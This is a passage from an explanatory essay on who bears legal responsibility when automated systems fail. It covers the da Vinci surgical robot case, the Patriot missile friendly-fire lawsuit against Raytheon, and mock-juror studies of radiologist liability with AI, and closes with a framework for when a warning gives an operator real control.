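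In 2008 Scott Bildsten used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 open prostate removals but only two with the robot, both under supervision. The robot's maker, Intuitive Surgical, advised surgeons to start with simple cases. It also advised against operating on patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or with earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and warned that patients must lie tilted steeply head-down.

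Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had had three such operations. Because of his weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. During the operation, the team found a tear in Taylor's rectum and had to finish by open surgery. Taylor was left incontinent and unable to walk unaided, and he died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued, and his widow Josette continued the case after he died. The surgeon and the hospital settled. The trial court dismissed the claim that the robot was defective, and a jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. On appeal, Justice Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, wrote for the majority of Washington's Supreme Court that Intuitive had to warn not only the surgeon but also the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. The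 court ordered a new trial and said the next jury should decide whether the warnings were adequate, not whether Intuitive had been careful in giving them.

Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but argued in dissent that only the hospital could sue over a breach. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a pro-business legal group, objected that the majority had not explained how warning the hospital could have helped Taylor, since the surgeon was the one using the robot.

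The majority reasoned that a hospital that knows the risks can set stricter conditions for its surgeons. Harrison let surgeons operate alone after two supervised procedures, although experts testified that surgeons became confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 procedures. A better-informed hospital might have required more supervised procedures, or that a surgeon's first patients be thin. But two other hospitals in the state required only three or four supervised procedures, so it is far from certain that Harrison, even if warned, would have stopped this operation.

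The ruling binds only courts applying Washington law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster called it an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow. The warnings concerned which patients to choose rather than how often the robot fails.

Because the surgeon had ignored "very specific warnings", the court allowed the next jury to consider whether his negligence was a "superseding cause", a later act that breaks the link between a maker's failure and the harm. This seems fair, since he had the warnings before the operation, could check each one against his patient, and was experienced in open surgery. A general warning that surgical robots sometimes injure patients would have been a much weaker reason to blame him.

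### The suit over the 2003 shootdown

Akiko White, the widow of the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003, had a harder time in court. American law generally bars suits against the government for deaths in military service, so she sued Raytheon, which made the Patriot. Reuters' *Woman Sues Raytheon Over Iraq Friendly Fire Death* (2007) reported her claim that the malfunction was widespread in the Patriot programme. Her complaint also alleged that Raytheon had known of the problem before her husband died.

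Raytheon answered that the Army had known too. The Arizona Daily Star reported a sworn statement by Daniel Kirby, a Raytheon director who had been an Army air-defence officer at the time. Kirby said the Army knew before the shootdown of documented cases in which Patriot had mistaken friendly vehicles for enemy targets. His employer stood to gain from this claim, but Hawley's account of the Army's tests supports it.

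Raytheon also blamed the operators. It argued that the tactical director had failed to call up more data on the target, and that nobody had given a "hold fire" order, which would have made the missile destroy itself in flight. According to Hawley, the director had meant only to ready the launchers, so he would have had to realise that one had fired before he could give that order. Raytheon cited decisions by senior officers as well. An airborne radar plane was correctly tracking White's aircraft as friendly, but the military had not connected Patriot to the rest of the air-defence network. No court tested any of these claims.

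Raytheon first argued that, under the political question doctrine, courts should not second-guess a military decision to deploy a weapon. The judge rejected this argument in December 2007.

The company also relied on the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. It protects the maker of military equipment from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of dangers that the maker knew about and the government did not. Because the required warning goes to the government, a contractor can keep its protection even if the Army never tells the crew.

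The court dismissed the case over state secrets without deciding whether Raytheon met those conditions, or whether Raytheon, the Army or the crew was responsible. In September 2008 the Secretary of the Army claimed the state secrets privilege over Patriot's identification software and the battery's rules of engagement. In December Judge Stearns (2008), in *White v. Raytheon Company*, accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but he dismissed the suit because he saw no practical way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing secrets.

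The outcome had a precedent in 1991, when Judge Winter also cited state secrets in upholding the dismissal of a suit against the makers of a missile defence system that had allegedly failed to protect a Navy frigate. Secrecy may protect soldiers from an enemy, but here it also kept their families from learning in court who had known of the faults.

Contractors have since lost some protection. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that in April the US Supreme Court let a soldier sue the contractor Fluor over a bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The soldier accused Fluor of failing to keep track of the bomber, who worked for the company. The Court held, 6–3, that the government's combat immunity protects a contractor only where the contractor's conduct can fairly count as the military's own decision.

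A weapon maker that disobeyed the Army's instructions by hiding failed tests from it might now be easier to sue. But *Boyle* still protects a maker if the Army knowingly approved its flawed design. According to the law firm Freshfields, the dissenting justices warned that suits like the one against Fluor could require classified material as evidence. A case about Patriot's software would have the same problem and might well end as White's did.

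### What mock jurors made of error rates

Few malpractice cases reach a public verdict, so researchers have used invented ones to study how people assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, they recruited 1,334 US adults. The participants acted as jurors in two cases, one in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a scan and one in which a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality.

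The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions. One did not mention AI. In the others, an AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates. These are results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
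| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Study participants judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that the AI had found than for missing one while working without AI. Learning the AI's error rates made them more lenient, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this also happened when the AI had found the abnormality.

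Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as infallible, and that once they know it makes mistakes, they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it. That could explain the leniency when the AI and the radiologist disagreed, but not the fall from 50% to 33%, because there they agreed. If participants saw that the AI's negative results were rarely wrong, they may instead have concluded that this bleed was hard to see, or that it was reasonable to rely on the AI.

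This is some evidence against the fear that publishing error rates will hurt operators. But the experiment tested the effect of telling jurors the rates. It did not compare a radiologist who had known them with one who had not, so it can't show whether warning an operator increases the blame she gets. The effect may also depend on the error rate. If 99 in 100 of an AI's alerts are right, telling jurors so would probably make a radiologist who dismissed an alert look worse.

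Judgments of responsibility also depend on how the radiologist uses the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 follow-up in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when he or she read it both before and after. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so participants were giving credit for the extra reading.

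Baird points out that such judgements discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and cost of needless tests. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found some sign of the same pressure outside radiology. Participants rated how reasonable a doctor had been, from 1 to 7, after a cancer patient came to harm. The most useful comparison is between two doctors who both gave the standard dose of chemotherapy, one on the AI's advice and one against it:

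| Participants | AI advised the standard dose | AI advised another dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 |

The public in both countries judged the doctor who had overruled the AI slightly more harshly, though the treatment was the same. The difference among the German doctors could be due to chance, which matters because German courts usually rely on medical experts rather than juries.

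In all three experiments, people read short invented cases and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear both sides' experts and argue with one another. Nobody has run a comparable test with a military court judging an air-defence crew.

### When a warning gives the operator control

An operator controls a failure only if she could prevent the harm by acting differently. A warning gives her more control if it leads her to act differently in a way that helps. To do this, the warning must be specific and arrive in time, and she must have something else she can do.

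A specific warning lets the operator tell when to act differently. If a robot fails once in 1,000 uses and the warning describes no sign of trouble, an operator could prevent that failure only by stopping the robot all 1,000 times. The warning is in time if she can act on it before the harm occurs. She must also have the equipment, authority and training to carry out an alternative that is no more dangerous than trusting the robot.

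If any of the three is missing, the warning gives her no control. Suppose that a careful operator would recognise 80% of a robot's failures from the warning, would have time to act in half of those, and would succeed in 90% of the cases where she acted. She would prevent

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of the failures

A perfect description of the fault would raise this to 45%, and a design that always gave her enough time would raise it to 72%. Even the most careful operator could not have prevented the rest, so it would be unfair to blame her for them just because she had read the warning.

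Real cases differ in which condition was missing:

| Operator | Specific? | In time? | Something else to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's surgeon, 2008 | Yes, with a limit on body mass index | Yes, before the operation | Open surgery, or a simpler first patient |
| Patriot crew at Dhahran, 1991 | No, only "very long run times" | Four days before, if it arrived | Restart the system |
| Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, 2003 | No | No | Wait, at the risk of being hit |
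| Pilots of Flight 447, 2009 | Partly | Yes, with about four minutes until the crash | Lower the nose |

Of these, only the surgeon clearly had all three. Flight 447 is the hardest to judge. The stall warning identified the problem, and the remedy was a basic part of flying. But when the nose rose too high, the computer rejected its own readings and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Elish notes that two of the three pilots had also spent most of their flying time monitoring highly automated aircraft. A warning that misleads the operator, or calls for a skill she has had little chance to practise, gives her less control than it seems to.

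Surgeons are also freer than soldiers to refuse a machine. A surgeon who learns that a robot is unreliable can usually operate without it or send the patient elsewhere, but a soldier ordered to run a Patriot battery can't refuse on the grounds that the manual lists a fault. The same warning therefore leaves more of the responsibility with her commander, who can move the battery, change its mode or connect it to better information.

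Assigning responsibility after an accident requires a record of what the operator knew and when. GAO's report does not record whether the warning about long run times reached the crew at Dhahran, so nobody can use it to judge them fairly. A maker or an army that wants to hold operators responsible for heeding a warning should be able to show that they received it and had practised the response. If the operator has only ten seconds and no safe alternative, the people who chose to field the machine under those conditions should be held responsible for its errors.
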